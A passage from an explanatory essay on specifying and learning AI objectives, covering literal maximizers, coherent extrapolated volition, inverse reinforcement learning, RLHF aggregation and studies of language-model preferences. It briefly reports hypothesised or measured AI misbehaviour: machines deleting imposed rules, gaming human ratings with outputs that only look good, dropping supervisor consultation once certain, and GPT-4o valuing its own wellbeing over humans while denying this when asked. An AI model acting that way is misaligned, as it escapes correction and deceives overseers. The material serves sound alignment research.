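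A faulty wish that is fairly safe when the device selects weakly among outcomes can be lethal when it selects strongly. Suppose that without the device, firefighters have a 1 in 10 chance of rescuing the mother, and the fatal explosion has a 1 in a million chance of happening. If the settings favour the explosion over the rescue by 99 to 1, the rescue is still about a thousand times more likely. If they favour it by a billion to one, the explosion becomes 10,000 times more likely than the rescue.

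A list of failed wishes also cannot prove that every wish fails. The forum post *Chaining the evil genie* accepts that most goals would be dangerous in a very powerful machine, but argues that safe ones need not be impossible or even difficult to find. A goal might omit most of what people value and still harm nobody, for instance by making the machine stop after a small task. Yudkowsky's story is better evidence that a short formula will be incomplete than that it will be catastrophic. The essay *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* considers machines that have strange motives but refuse opportunities to take power. It is more optimistic about such machines than Yudkowsky is, but still calls relying on them extremely dangerous.

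### What a literal maximizer would do with a moral theory

Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), two of Yudkowsky's colleagues at MIRI, put moral theories through a similar test in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*. They imagine a genie that will enforce one set of moral principles throughout the universe forever. The genie is powerful enough to use methods nobody expects, and it follows definitions literally. They argue that a sufficiently advanced machine would resemble this genie, and they ask what it would do if given each of several well-known objectives.

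*Pleasure.* According to the neuroscience they cite, pleasure is not a sensation but a "pleasure gloss" that small regions of the brain add to sensations. A machine that maximized this gloss could rewire everyone to feel the greatest possible pleasure while lying motionless on the ground. The error here is an omission, because friendship, knowledge and achievement are not inputs to the formula. If the programmer defines pleasure more broadly, as any reward signal in a brain or a computer, the machine could instead build trillions of tiny minds, each with its signal at its maximum. This formula arguably also has a combination error, since it adds up signals without limit and lets sheer numbers outweigh everything else.

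A machine that minimized human suffering could painlessly kill everyone, because a world without people contains no human suffering. That goal omits everything good in people's lives and their wish to go on living.

Suppose a formula counts satisfied desires and, like Oesterheld's, treats a desire as satisfied only if the thing desired really happens. Even so, a machine could score higher by rewiring people to want only to lie quietly on the ground than by building a world that suits their present wishes. One reason is that a person's preferences may contradict one another, so that no world can satisfy them all. Another is that people compete for things that only one of them can have. The contradictions are conflicts between judgements, and the machine removes them by changing the people who judge. It can do so because the formula ignores how a desire came about, which also allowed Oesterheld's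 machine to alter a woman's wishes when she was 20.

Instead of defining a goal, a programmer could give a machine rules that forbid certain actions. If the rules are separate from the machine's goals, they are obstacles to those goals, and the machine may delete them or build another machine without them. If the rules are part of its goals, someone has to define their terms. A rule against harming humans has the same faults as a formula for pleasure if it defines harm as pain. Even with a good definition of harm, judgements conflict when every available action, including doing nothing, harms someone.

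A machine could instead work out moral principles from cases that people have already judged. Muehlhauser and Helm object with a story about an army that trained a neural network to spot tanks among trees. The photographs with tanks were taken on a sunny day and those without were taken on a cloudy one, so the network learned to recognize the weather. (Yudkowsky tells the story with the weather reversed and says he never found an original source for it.) Nobody writes a list of inputs for a machine that learns this way, so nobody can find an omission by reading one.

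Muehlhauser and Helm acknowledge that these cases leave many moral theories untested, including prioritarianism and virtue ethics, and invite readers to test the rest. Each test also depends on the reader's intuition that the result is bad. A convinced hedonist might welcome trillions of tiny blissful minds, and Harsanyi would want a better reason to reject them than disgust.

Partly for this reason, Muehlhauser and Helm turn to psychology. In one experiment, men looked at photographs of two women and pointed to the face they found more attractive. The researchers sometimes used sleight of hand to give them the other photograph, and very few noticed. The rest readily explained a choice they had never made. One said he liked the woman's smile, although he had picked a woman with a solemn face. Muehlhauser and Helm add that brain studies suggest people value a thing partly by habit and partly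 by thinking about its consequences, and that how much they value it depends on what they compare it with.

This is good evidence that people cannot reliably report what they want, which makes a formula harder to write. It is weaker evidence that their wants are complex, because a complicated brain could still serve a simple aim.

### Happiness as the difference between what one gets and what one expected

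Perhaps the definitions of pleasure were just too crude. In *A Definition of Happiness for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Daswani and Leike (2015) define happiness much more carefully for programs that learn by trial and error. They set aside whether such programs are conscious. They treat reward as the equivalent of pleasure and distinguish it from happiness, since a person can enjoy pleasures and still be unhappy.

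At each step the agent receives a reward, r. It also keeps an estimate, V, of the total reward still to come. Future rewards count for less the further away they are, and a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much less. Happiness at that step is

happiness = r + γ × V(after) − V(before),

where V(before) is the agent's estimate before the step and V(after) is its estimate afterwards. The first two terms measure how well things now look, and the last measures how well the agent thought they would go. The difference has two sources. The reward may be larger than the agent expected, which Daswani and Leike call *payout*, or the agent may learn something that raises its hopes for the future, which they call *good news*. In one of their examples, Mary gets a free drink on a flight just before she hears that the engines have failed. The payout is positive, but the news is so bad that she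 is unhappy overall.

They wanted the definition to meet four requirements:

1. *Scaling.* Multiplying every reward by a positive number, or adding the same number to each, should not change the agent's happiness, because the agent's task remains the same.
2. *Subjectivity.* Happiness should depend only on information the agent has.
3. *Commensurability.* It should be possible to tell which of two agents is happier by subtracting one score from the other.
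4. *Agreement.* The definition should fit experimental data on human happiness.

The definition fully meets only the second requirement. If someone doubles all the rewards and the agent adjusts its estimates, its happiness scores also double, and only their sign stays the same. So even this formula for a single feeling has the problem of interpersonal comparison, because the sizes of two agents' scores cannot show which agent is happier. Agent A can use its own expectations to evaluate B's experiences, but A may conclude that B is happier while B, using the same method, concludes that A is.

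To test the formula against people's reported happiness, Daswani and Leike used data from a smartphone game that Robb Rutledge and colleagues had run with 18,420 people. Players made 30 choices between a guaranteed number of points and a 50-50 gamble, and regularly rated their happiness from 0 to 100. Daswani and Leike removed people whose ratings never changed, then correlated the formula's predictions with each remaining person's ratings. The mean correlation was 0.56, where 1 would be a perfect fit. Adding up past rewards, with recent ones counting for more, did slightly better, at 0.59, and Rutledge's own model reached 0.60. Daswani and Leike call the result inconclusive. The average reward in the game was close to zero, so a reward and its difference from expectation were nearly the same.

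The two ideas differ when life is steadily good. Suppose an agent receives a reward of 1 at every step forever, with a discount factor of 0.9. Once it has learned this, its estimate of the future is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, which adds up to 10. Its happiness at each step is then 1 + 0.9 × 10 − 10 = 0. Its happiness would also be 0 if the reward were always 1,000 or always −1,000, so the formula gives a lifetime of torment the same score as a lifetime of delight, provided the agent has come to expect it.

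Daswani and Leike prove that, in general, an agent that knows its world has an expected happiness of zero, whatever it does. For such an agent, V(before) is by definition the average of r + γ × V(after) over everything that might happen next, so subtracting it leaves an average of zero. Single steps can still bring good or bad luck, but these cancel out on average. Daswani and Leike see some support for this in studies of lottery winners and accident victims, most of which found that people returned to their usual level of happiness after a while. The definition doesn't explain why some people's usual level is higher than others'.

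The formula may therefore describe one real feeling fairly well, the lift that comes from doing better than expected, but it would be a terrible objective. Suppose rewards are never below 0, and someone fixes the agent's estimate of its future at −10. Even if the agent receives nothing, its happiness at every step is 0 − 9 + 10 = 1, which is more than the well-informed agent gets from a reward of 1,000. A literal maximizer would therefore keep its subjects permanently and wrongly pessimistic. Daswani and Leike note this possibility and point out that such an agent would not act sensibly. The formula omits how well the agent's life is going, because the subtraction removes that and leaves only the surprise.

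### Does complexity matter if a machine can learn?

People recognize faces easily, but nobody can write down a complete rule for doing so. Programs have learned to do it from examples. The length of a concept's definition may therefore be an obstacle only to someone who tries to write it by hand. In 2001, Bill Hibbard proposed that simple machines learn to recognize happiness from people's faces, voices and body language, and that more intelligent machines then have the result built in as their goal.

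Yudkowsky predicted that such a machine would fill the galaxy with molecule-sized smiley faces. Hibbard replied that a superintelligence would recognize expressions better than people do and would not mistake a molecular smiley for a happy person. In *Magical Categories* (2008), Yudkowsky answers that the training examples do not determine which concept a program learns. A program that has seen only photographs of smiles, frowns, cats and boats could learn a concept that includes molecular smileys or one that excludes them, since both fit every photograph. Which one it learns depends on how it generalizes. People reject the molecular smileys because of other things they value, which the photographs do not show.

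His second answer holds even if the program learns exactly what people mean by a smile. A weak machine can produce smiles only by pleasing people, so it appears to work well, but a powerful one could wire everyone's face into a permanent smile. Learning has solved the problem of defining "smile", but choosing smiles as the objective is still a mistake.

Hibbard's objection still succeeds against part of the complexity argument, because people's inability to write a long description of their values is not decisive if a machine can learn it. *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023) revives the objection in light of the language model GPT-4. Yudkowsky maintains that his argument was always about what a machine must be made to want, not what it can understand.

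### Asking what people would want under better conditions

Muehlhauser and Helm say that a machine's goals must be explicit to be safe, yet they also argue that human values are too complex to specify. They propose specifying a procedure instead of a list of values. A short instruction can refer to something very long, as "the books in this library" refers to millions of sentences without repeating any of them. Similarly, a formula could refer to what people would value if they were better informed and had thought longer. Philosophers call theories that define value this way *ideal preference* theories.

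Yudkowsky's version is coherent extrapolated volition. He explains "volition" with a man named Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Fred's decision is for box A, but his volition is for box B, because he would choose it if he knew where the diamond was. Yudkowsky extends the idea well beyond missing facts, and says the machine should work out what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had developed further together. Suppose Fred plans to kill a man named Steve and says that Steve is a danger to others. If Fred's real motive is hatred, and he believes that hatred never justifies killing, his volition does not include the murder.

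The machine would act only where these extrapolated wishes agree strongly enough. In Yudkowsky's view, a strong, consistent wish held by 10% of people might outweigh a weak and confused one held by 60%, and it should take less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. He also wanted the procedure to be able to replace itself if people's extrapolated wishes favoured a different one.

Muehlhauser and Helm hope that this process would remove contradictions from people's values and make them simpler. They suggest starting with the brain, where habit may interfere with a system that weighs consequences and so make people's choices inconsistent. If that system is more consistent, researchers might be able to extract a utility function from it and treat the influence of habit as error. But treating it as error already assumes an answer to an ethical question, because someone who keeps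 a promise from habit may not regard that as a mistake to correct.

The instruction is short only because it leaves the procedure undefined. Muehlhauser and Helm ask which method of extrapolation to use, whose values to include and whether different people's values would converge. They also ask whether anyone could run the calculation, or run it without unacceptable harm. Yudkowsky concedes that some of the problems he was working on might be "impossible or ill-defined".

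Even one person may have no single answer. Yudkowsky imagines asking a hunter-gatherer how to program a safe AI. The man would need years of education before he could reply, and his reply would probably depend on what happened during those years. Yudkowsky calls this unpredictability *spread*. If the spread is too great, he wants the machine to leave the question open, ask a programmer or shut down. That is a sensible precaution, but the procedure could then give no answer to the questions people disagree about most. Weighing one person's strong wish against another's weak one also requires a common scale, which neither Harsanyi nor Oesterheld could derive from preferences alone.

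It is also unclear how anyone could check the result. Yudkowsky considers appointing a "Last Judge" to look at the predicted future and approve or reject it. But he expects any future shaped by real moral progress to contain something that would horrify people today, just as interracial marriage would have horrified many Americans in 1800. If the judge is horrified, the calculation may have gone wrong, or the judge may be making the same kind of mistake as those Americans.

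## The view that a utility function can be learned from people

Nobody knows how to carry out coherent extrapolated volition. Value learning is a more modest approach that infers a utility function from what people do, choose or say today. A program might pick up values that its programmers would have forgotten to list. But values can't be observed directly, so every method needs some assumption about how they are connected to behaviour.

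### Inferring goals from behaviour

*Inverse reinforcement learning* infers a reward that would explain observed behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning searches for the behaviour that earns the most of a given reward. Suppose an engineer applies the inverse method to the log of an experienced dispatcher, who often passes over a patient who would gain five years of life to reach one who would gain three but has waited an hour. A reward that counts only life-years fits this log badly, and adding waiting time improves the fit. The algorithm can learn how much weight to give waiting, but only if someone recorded the waiting times.

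*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) explains why engineers often prefer learning a reward to copying the dispatcher. A copy cannot do better than the original, and it may be useless when a new hospital opens and the old routes no longer make sense. A reward still applies then, and it is usually a much shorter description of the task.

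The first algorithms, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell published in 2000, looked for the reward under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by the widest margin. This works if the person acts optimally. Most later methods instead assume *noisy rationality*, in which people choose an action with a probability proportional to e raised to the power of its value. A noisily rational person makes mistakes, but rarely large ones. If one action is worth 2 units more than another, the person chooses it e², or about 7.4, times as often.

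People's mistakes often follow a pattern. Someone who has decided to quit smoking may still buy a packet of cigarettes every evening. An algorithm that assumes noisy rationality will infer that this person wants to smoke, and each purchase will strengthen that inference.

Assistance games are meant to reduce the damage from wrong conclusions. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed them in 2016 under the name *cooperative inverse reinforcement learning*. A person and a machine play a game in which both receive the same reward, but only the person knows what it is. The machine therefore has a reason to watch the person, ask questions and accept correction.

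Suppose a machine has a plan to move ambulances to a new depot. It assigns a probability of 0.6 to the plan being worth 10 to the supervisor and 0.4 to it being worth −20. Going ahead has an expected value of 6 − 8 = −2, and doing nothing has a value of 0. If the machine asks first and the supervisor approves only a good plan, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 = 6. So the machine asks, even without a rule telling it to. If the supervisor misjudges the plan one time in five, asking still has the highest expected value, at 4.8 − 1.6 = 3.2.

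The machine's incentive to consult a supervisor disappears once it is certain. If it is sure the plan is worth 10, consulting a supervisor who wrongly rejects one good plan in five lowers the expected value to 8. The safety of an assistance game therefore depends on the machine staying unsure for as long as it could be wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann cite earlier work in which a mistaken model of human rewards led to disastrous decisions made with high confidence. To avoid this, the machine needs a correct account of how people's answers and actions relate to what they want, including when they make mistakes.

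### A rational agent and a perverse one

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that no amount of observation can separate what a person wants from how they pursue it. They describe a person as a pair, (p, R). The reward, R, is what the person wants. The *planner*, p, turns those wants into behaviour, so it includes all the person's skill, bias and confusion. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour, p(R), and has to work out both parts from it.

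Imagine three dispatchers who each receive a call about a cardiac arrest:

| Dispatcher | Reward for sending the ambulance | Reward for keeping it | How the dispatcher chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | 1 | 0 | Takes the option with the highest reward |
| Perverse | −1 | 0 | Takes the option with the lowest reward |
| Indifferent | 0 | 0 | Sends ambulances out of pure habit |

All three dispatchers send the ambulance. The perverse dispatcher wants the patient to die but is so bad at achieving this that they save the patient every time. No one thinks such a person exists, but nothing in the log rules them out. A machine that accepted this explanation and tried to help the dispatcher would not send the ambulance.

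The same construction works for any person. Every planner p has an opposite, −p, which responds to any reward as p would respond to its negative. If −p is given the reward −R, the two minus signs cancel, so the behaviour is again p(R). An observer who initially considers (p, R) and (−p, −R) equally likely will still do so after watching the person for a lifetime.

Inverse reinforcement learning already had familiar ambiguities. An observer can't tell a reward from its double, for example, but this is harmless because the same behaviour is best under both. Other ambiguities disappear when the observer sees how the person acts in enough different environments. The ambiguity between goals and errors remains, because the rational and perverse dispatchers act alike in every possible environment. It can also lead to large *regret*, which is the reward a course of action loses compared with the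 best one. Without further assumptions, whatever a machine does, some reward that fits the person's behaviour would leave it with at least half of the largest possible regret.

When theories fit the data equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a pair, and find that preferring the simplest pair does not help. The program for the perverse dispatcher is only two minus signs longer than the one for the rational dispatcher. Other absurd explanations are shorter than the true one. For example, an observer can say that a person gets a reward of 1 for doing exactly what they do and 0 for anything else, which makes everyone perfectly rational by definition.

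The true explanation is probably much longer, because it has to describe each bias. In one experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A correct planner would have to include that difference. The claim that the true explanation is longer is a conjecture supported by examples, but the result about opposite pairs is proved, assuming a reasonable choice of programming language.

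Learning a utility function from people's behavior also requires what Armstrong and Mindermann call *normative assumptions*, which are beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as acting sensibly. People must share many of these assumptions, since they often agree about who is making a mistake. Noisy rationality is one such assumption. Researchers have also modeled particular biases, such as giving too much weight to the near future, and inferred them together with people's preferences.

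We can rule out the perverse dispatcher with a weak assumption, such as that people get what they want more often than they would by acting at random. The smoker is a harder case because conflicting assumptions fit the same behaviour. Under one assumption, the evening packet is a lapse and the resolution is the real preference. Under another, the resolution is wishful thinking. Choosing between them is an ethical judgement about which of the smoker's conflicting wishes to favour.

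Asking people which of their actions were mistakes does not settle which actions express their values either. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a comparison in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and an experiment in which people changed their minds about what was rational after hearing an argument. A programmer who uses value learning therefore does not have to write down every value, but still has to take a position on which parts of human behaviour express values.

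### Learning a reward from pairwise choices

Chatbot developers usually show people two answers to the same question and ask which is better, instead of observing their everyday behavior. They use many of these comparisons to fit a *reward model*, a program that can score any answer, and then train the chatbot to produce answers with high scores. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

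The normal assumption that connects choices to scores is the Bradley–Terry formula. As Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, write it, the probability that someone chooses a over b is

P(a over b) = e^u(a) / (e^u(a) + e^u(b)),

where u(a) and u(b) are the utilities of the two answers. If they are equal, the probability is 0.5. If people choose a three times out of four, then u(a) is higher than u(b) by the natural logarithm of 3, or about 1.1. The developer looks for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable.

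The formula applies the same noisy rationality model to pairs of options. It estimates the strength of a preference from how often people fail to act on it. This is reasonable when one person's attention wanders. But when the choices come from thousands of people, three votes out of four for one option may instead mean that a quarter of them want something different, and the formula gives the same result in both cases.

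### What pooling does to a minority

Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term *hidden context* for anything that influences people's choices but is not an input to the reward model. In their example, a company trains an assistant to help high-school students apply to college. Most of its customers come from rich families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. The company does not record family income, so the reward model learns to rate information about the grant as unhelpful.

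Suppose 80% of the students are rich and 20% are poor. Rich students get a utility of 1 from advice on essays and 0 from information about the grant. Poor students get 10 from the grant information and 0 from the essay advice. The average utility is 0.8 for the essay advice and 2 for the grant information. But each student's comparison counts equally, so the essay advice wins 80% of the comparisons and gets the higher score. The formula's inputs omit family income, though nobody chose to leave it out.

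Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, given unlimited data on randomly selected pairs, the reward model ranks answers by their *Borda count*, the average probability that an answer wins against the others. This measure is named after a voting rule, and with more than two answers, ranking by it is not the same as majority rule.

Adding four dull answers about campus life changes which answer scores highest, even though no student changes their mind. Rich students still like the essay advice best, then the grant information, then the dull answers. Poor students like the grant information best and the essay advice least, since it is no use to them until they know how to pay. The essay advice beats each of the other five answers 80% of the time, so its Borda count is 0.80. The grant information beats the essay advice 20% of the time and the dull answers every time, so its count is higher,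 at (0.2 + 4) / 5 = 0.84.

The ranking of two answers thus depends on which other answers the company happened to include. Students can also benefit from lying. If one student in ten is rich and pretends to like the grant information least, its count falls to (0.2 + 3.6) / 5 = 0.76, and the essay advice ranks first again.

Siththaranjan and colleagues suggest estimating a range of scores for each answer instead of a single score. A wide range suggests that people disagree or that the data mix different goals. They tested this on data in which some raters had judged how helpful an answer was and others how harmless. The ranges revealed the conflict, and a rule that marked down answers with uncertain scores was much less likely to select the harmful answers that some prompts trick chatbots into giving. Somebody still has to decide what to do about the disagreement.

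### How much utility a pooled reward can lose

People with strong preferences make fewer mistakes, so pooled choices should contain some information about how strong preferences are. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) calculate how much in *Distortion of AI Alignment*. In their model, each user has separate utilities between 0 and 1 and chooses according to the Bradley–Terry formula, in which a number β sets how reliable the choices are. With β = 5, a user who values one answer at 1 and another at 0 picks the better one 99.3% of the time.

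Suppose the poor students, who make up 20% of the total, value the grant information at 1 and the essay advice at 0, while the rich students value the essay advice at 0.15 and the grant information at 0. The average utility is 0.20 for the grant information and 0.12 for the essay advice. Poor students choose the grant information 99.3% of the time. Rich students have only a weak preference, so they choose it by mistake 32% of the time. The grant information therefore gets 0.2 × 0.993 + 0.8 × 0.32, or about 46% of all choices, and the essay advice still gets the majority despite its lower average utility.

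A poor student cares almost seven times as much as a rich one, but their vote cannot become much more reliable than 99%. A group of identical students who all valued the essay advice about 0.04 more than the grant information would produce the same 46%. The reward model fits the preferences of one of these identical students, who resembles nobody in the data. Gölz and colleagues call this student a "mythical user".

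They define the *distortion* of a method as the best average utility available divided by the average utility that the method achieves, in the worst case over all possible populations. In the example the ratio is 0.20 / 0.12, or about 1.7. If each user makes only one comparison, every method has a distortion of at least

(β / 2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β),

which is about 2.5 when β = 5. The missing information is not in the data, so a cleverer algorithm cannot recover it.

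For large β, RLHF's distortion is at least about β, twice this minimum. Developers also normally limit how far the trained chatbot can move from the original one, and under that constraint the worst-case distortion grows exponentially with β. If the two answers in each comparison are not drawn independently, the distortion has no upper limit. Nash learning from human feedback, an alternative to RLHF, looks for a mixture of answers that no other permitted mixture would beat in head-to-head comparisons. Its distortion stays at about β / 2, the lowest possible, with or without the constraint. It would still choose the essay advice in the example, because that advice wins the only comparison.

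These are worst cases, and an ordinary population may lose much less. The calculation also assumes that one student's 0.15 and another's 1 are on the same scale, which is the interpersonal comparison that Harsanyi's theorem left open. So even in a best case for value learning, where everyone has a definite utility function and all the functions are comparable, pooled choices can select the wrong answer.

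### Whether language models already contain the missing function

Matthew Barnett drew a more hopeful conclusion from GPT-4, OpenAI's leading language model when he wrote *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*. People at MIRI had long described two problems: specifying a function that separates good outcomes from bad ones as people would, and building a machine that aims to maximize it. Barnett argued that GPT-4 had nearly solved the first. It usually gave sensible answers to ethical questions and did what users meant instead of what they literally said. He expected that programmers would soon be able to ask such a model whether an outcome was good and use its answers as a "human value function" about as accurate as an ordinary person's judgment.

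His claim was about having the function in a form that people can consult. A machine might understand values perfectly and still stay silent or lie, whereas GPT-4 answered when asked. He did not claim that GPT-4 cared about human values, or that MIRI had expected AI never to understand them. He also thought an ordinary person's standard was the right one, because Yudkowsky's story of the burning building was about what the user already wished for, not an ideal morality.

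Yudkowsky, Nate Soares and Rob Bensinger, all of MIRI, replied in the comments on *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*. Yudkowsky wrote that since 1996 he had never thought it would be hard for a superintelligence to predict what people approve of. He thought the hard part was getting something into a machine's preferences, and he had stressed the complexity of wishes because it made that part harder and more dangerous. He compared progress in prediction to better ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine. Such a machine might use them if it could exist, but a lack of good bearings is not what makes it impossible.

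Soares objected to using an ordinary person as the standard, because someone can answer moral dilemmas well without being able to name something that stays good when a powerful machine optimizes for it. He recalled an old argument by Yudkowsky about a machine that does not know whether its goal is what people value or what they rate highly. The machine can find out by building something that only looks good and seeing whether it gets a high rating. Ordinary people would rate it highly, which would confirm the wrong goal.

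Soares did not think that ordinary people could write down a safe objective directly, but he thought that sufficiently careful people could point to one indirectly, as coherent extrapolated volition tries to do. He estimated that the whole task of choosing something worth optimizing for was less than a fifth of the alignment problem, so even completely solving Barnett's part of that task would not have changed his outlook much.

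Bensinger asked what a programmer gains by consulting an AI when they could always have consulted a human. He added that GPT-4 had learned many very complicated things, so its learning human values did not show that those values were simple. He conceded that he and Yudkowsky had not expected AI to become so good with language so early. Barnett replied that a function inside a computer is considerably more valuable than a person one can ask. Another commenter explained that this is because a person is too slow to check every decision and lacks the context, while a language model can follow the machine's reasoning as it happens.

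Much of this argument was about what MIRI used to believe, and each side kept finding that the other had misread it. They disagreed less on the substance than it seemed. Barnett said that his function would not make a machine care, and the MIRI writers did not deny that GPT-4 could judge ordinary cases. They disagreed about whether the ability to judge ordinary cases is most of what a safe objective requires. One commenter, Vojta Kovarik, described the requirement as robustness. On this view, the machine must keep caring about people's preferences in new situations and under much stronger optimization, which conversations with GPT-4 did not test.

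It is also unclear which ordinary person the function should match. If people disagree, a model trained on everyone's writing and ratings may have learned the values of a person who doesn't exist.

### Choosing between life stories

Barnett relied on the general experience of talking to GPT-4. Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, measured how closely a newer model, GPT-5.4, matches people's choices about what makes a life worth having. They gave the model and a broad sample of Americans the same pairs of life stories and asked which life they would prefer for themselves.

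A research assistant wrote 28 stories, mostly before language models were widely available. Each describes one person's work, family, friendships, hobbies and cause of death. In one, a woman called Mia plays in a folk band with her brothers, collects cowboy boots, never marries and dies of meningitis. The researchers then varied five details at random: household income, age at death (between 60 and 90), year of death, whether the story included a sentence about hardship at work, and whether it included one about good health.

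In the spring of 2025, 3,050 people who passed checks for rushing and AI use each judged six pairs. Of these, 2,162 gave valid answers in a second round, which included one pair they had seen before. The two rounds produced 31,272 choices, and the researchers weighted the sample to resemble the adult population. GPT-5.4 was told it was an adult American and judged the same pairs twice, once with an immediate one-letter answer and once after written reasoning. The human results were not yet public, so the model could not have learned them from published work.

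Two people who saw the same pair agreed 61% of the time, a correlation of 0.22. The correlation between a person and GPT-5.4 was 0.33 when the model answered immediately and 0.36 when it reasoned first. The model's answer therefore predicts a person's choice better than a stranger's answer does.

This does not mean that GPT-5.4 knows people better than they know themselves, because people's choices are inconsistent. When the same person saw the same pair about four weeks later, they made the same choice only 74% of the time. Abdel Haq and colleagues estimate from this that people answer as if at random about 30% of the time. Without that noise, an average of 80% of people would prefer the same life in a pair. A model that always inferred the majority's preference correctly, but was as noisy as GPT-5.4, would have a correlation of 0.38 with people's immediate choices. GPT-5.4's actual correlation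 is 0.33, about 86% of that, so Abdel Haq and colleagues estimate that it correctly infers the majority's preference in 86% of pairs. With reasoning, the estimate is 92%.

Both estimates depend on the assumptions about noise, and each has a standard error of about 12 percentage points. The true rate for immediate answers could plausibly be anywhere from 63% to 100%.

The researchers also asked how much income people and the model would give up for other things. This is a harder test, because a model could often guess the better life without weighing income against longevity as people do. When GPT-5.4 answered immediately, its values for the 28 whole stories rose one for one with the human values, which explained 84% of the variation. With reasoning, the slope was 1.28 and the human values explained 58% of the variation.

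Among the individual details, only longevity and hardship at work had human values precise enough to compare with the model's. Based on the published coefficients, GPT-5.4 gave longevity about 45% more weight than people did when it answered immediately, and gave avoiding hardship about 30% less. Both gaps are within the margin of error. With reasoning, it gave longevity more than twice the human weight, a gap too large to be chance, and avoiding hardship about 75% more. Reasoning made the model better at predicting choices but worse at matching the rates at which people trade one good for another. Abdel Haq and colleagues suggest that such trade-offs may depend more on feeling than on deliberation.

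A formula that is off by 45% on the value of longevity contains a combination error, and the error would matter for a policy that trades money against years of life. Still, a programmer writing the formula by hand would have little chance of coming this close, and certainly couldn't do so for dozens of features of a life at once. The experiment supports Barnett on this narrow point.

The experiment supports him only for majorities, however. In an average pair of lives, a fifth of people truly prefer the one most people reject, and a model that always predicts the majority's choice is wrong about all of them. Giving GPT-5.4 each person's age, sex and family situation, and even their answers to eight questions about their attitudes, did not meaningfully improve the match. The participants were all American, and they chose lives for themselves, so the results do not cover what people think is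 fair to others. The experiment also cannot separate preferences from shared biases, as Abdel Haq and colleagues acknowledge. If Americans systematically underrate hardship when they read about it, a model that matches their choices has learned the mistake too. This is a new form of Armstrong and Mindermann's problem, since a model trained on human writing can predict p(R) very well without anyone knowing which part of it is R.

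### Exchange rates between lives

GPT-5.4 was playing an adult American, whereas Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked language models for their own preferences. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They showed 23 models pairs of these descriptions, each in both orders, and required the models to pick one.

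They then fitted a utility function to each model's choices. Their formula resembles Bradley–Terry, but it gives each outcome a bell curve of possible utilities, with a mean μ and a variance σ². The probability of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ converts the result into a probability between 0 and 1. If the means are equal the probability is 0.5, and it rises as x pulls ahead.

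Utility functions described the choices of larger models better. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle like that of the three patients P, Q and R. Their preferences between lotteries also came closer to expected utility. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the outcome with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. That is far above chance, but the fitted function leaves many answers unexplained.

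Consistent preferences can still be terrible. To find out how the models weigh lives, Mazeika and colleagues varied the number of people, N, and fitted a curve for each country:

U(N) = a × ln(N) + b.

If a is 1 for both Japan and the United States, and b is 2.3 for Japan and 0 for the United States, then one Japanese life has the same utility as ten American lives, because the natural logarithm of 10 is about 2.3. This is roughly the exchange rate Mazeika and colleagues found for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. The model's utilities also ranked lives in Pakistan above lives in China, and lives in China above lives in the United States. They ranked its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American, and the wellbeing of other AIs above that of some humans. Mazeika and colleagues note that the same model may deny such preferences when asked directly.

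The logarithm also implies that going from one life to two adds as much utility as going from a million to two million. Most people would reject this as firmly as they reject the difference between countries. The researchers chose the shape of the curve, but report that it often fits the choices very well.

It is unclear how much these choices reveal about values, because the models had to pick A or B and could not answer that all lives count equally. A model that valued all lives equally could show this only by choosing each option half the time. Abdel Haq and colleagues found that the order of the options affects GPT-4o more when it is close to undecided. Swapping the order of two life stories moved the probability of choosing a given story by about 28 percentage points in those cases, compared with about 11 when the model was fairly sure. Averaging over both orders, as Mazeika and colleagues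 did, cancels a simple bias towards the first option, but it may not remove every other effect of wording. Still, a wording effect would have to be persistent to produce a ratio of ten to one between countries, and a health service that used the model's choices to allocate care would get the biased result whatever its cause.

The two experiments fit Yudkowsky's distinction between predicting preferences and having them. One model, asked to answer as an American, came close to what most Americans choose. Another, asked for its own preference, made choices that most Americans would find repugnant. But these were different models answering different questions, and neither acted on its choices with real lives at stake.

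Mazeika and colleagues propose correcting a model's utilities directly. They simulated a citizens' assembly whose members had profiles drawn from American census data, and trained a model to match the assembly's preferences. The model's political bias fell, including on questions outside the training. But the method needs target preferences, and here those were a simulation of what people would want. Someone also had to decide who sat in the assembly and how to combine its members' preferences when they disagreed.

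## The view that an objective should leave some comparisons open

A utility function learned from people still gives every outcome a number, so it ranks every pair of outcomes, including pairs that people rank inconsistently or cannot rank at all. Some philosophers and computer scientists think a decision algorithm's objective should instead leave some pairs unranked. Much of their case comes from population ethics, which compares outcomes in which different numbers of people exist. Philosophers in this field have proved that no complete ordering satisfies certain sets of conditions, each of which seems hard to deny.

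### Totals, averages and thresholds

Suppose a number measures how well each person's whole life goes, with 0 for a life that is neither good nor bad for the person living it. One possible future contains 1,000 people with excellent lives, at welfare 100. Another contains 200,000 people whose lives are barely worth living, at welfare 1. A formula that adds up welfare ranks the second future higher, because its total is 200,000 and the first future's is 100,000. However many excellent lives there are, under this formula enough lives that are barely worth living will outweigh them. The philosopher Derek Parfit called this the Repugnant Conclusion.

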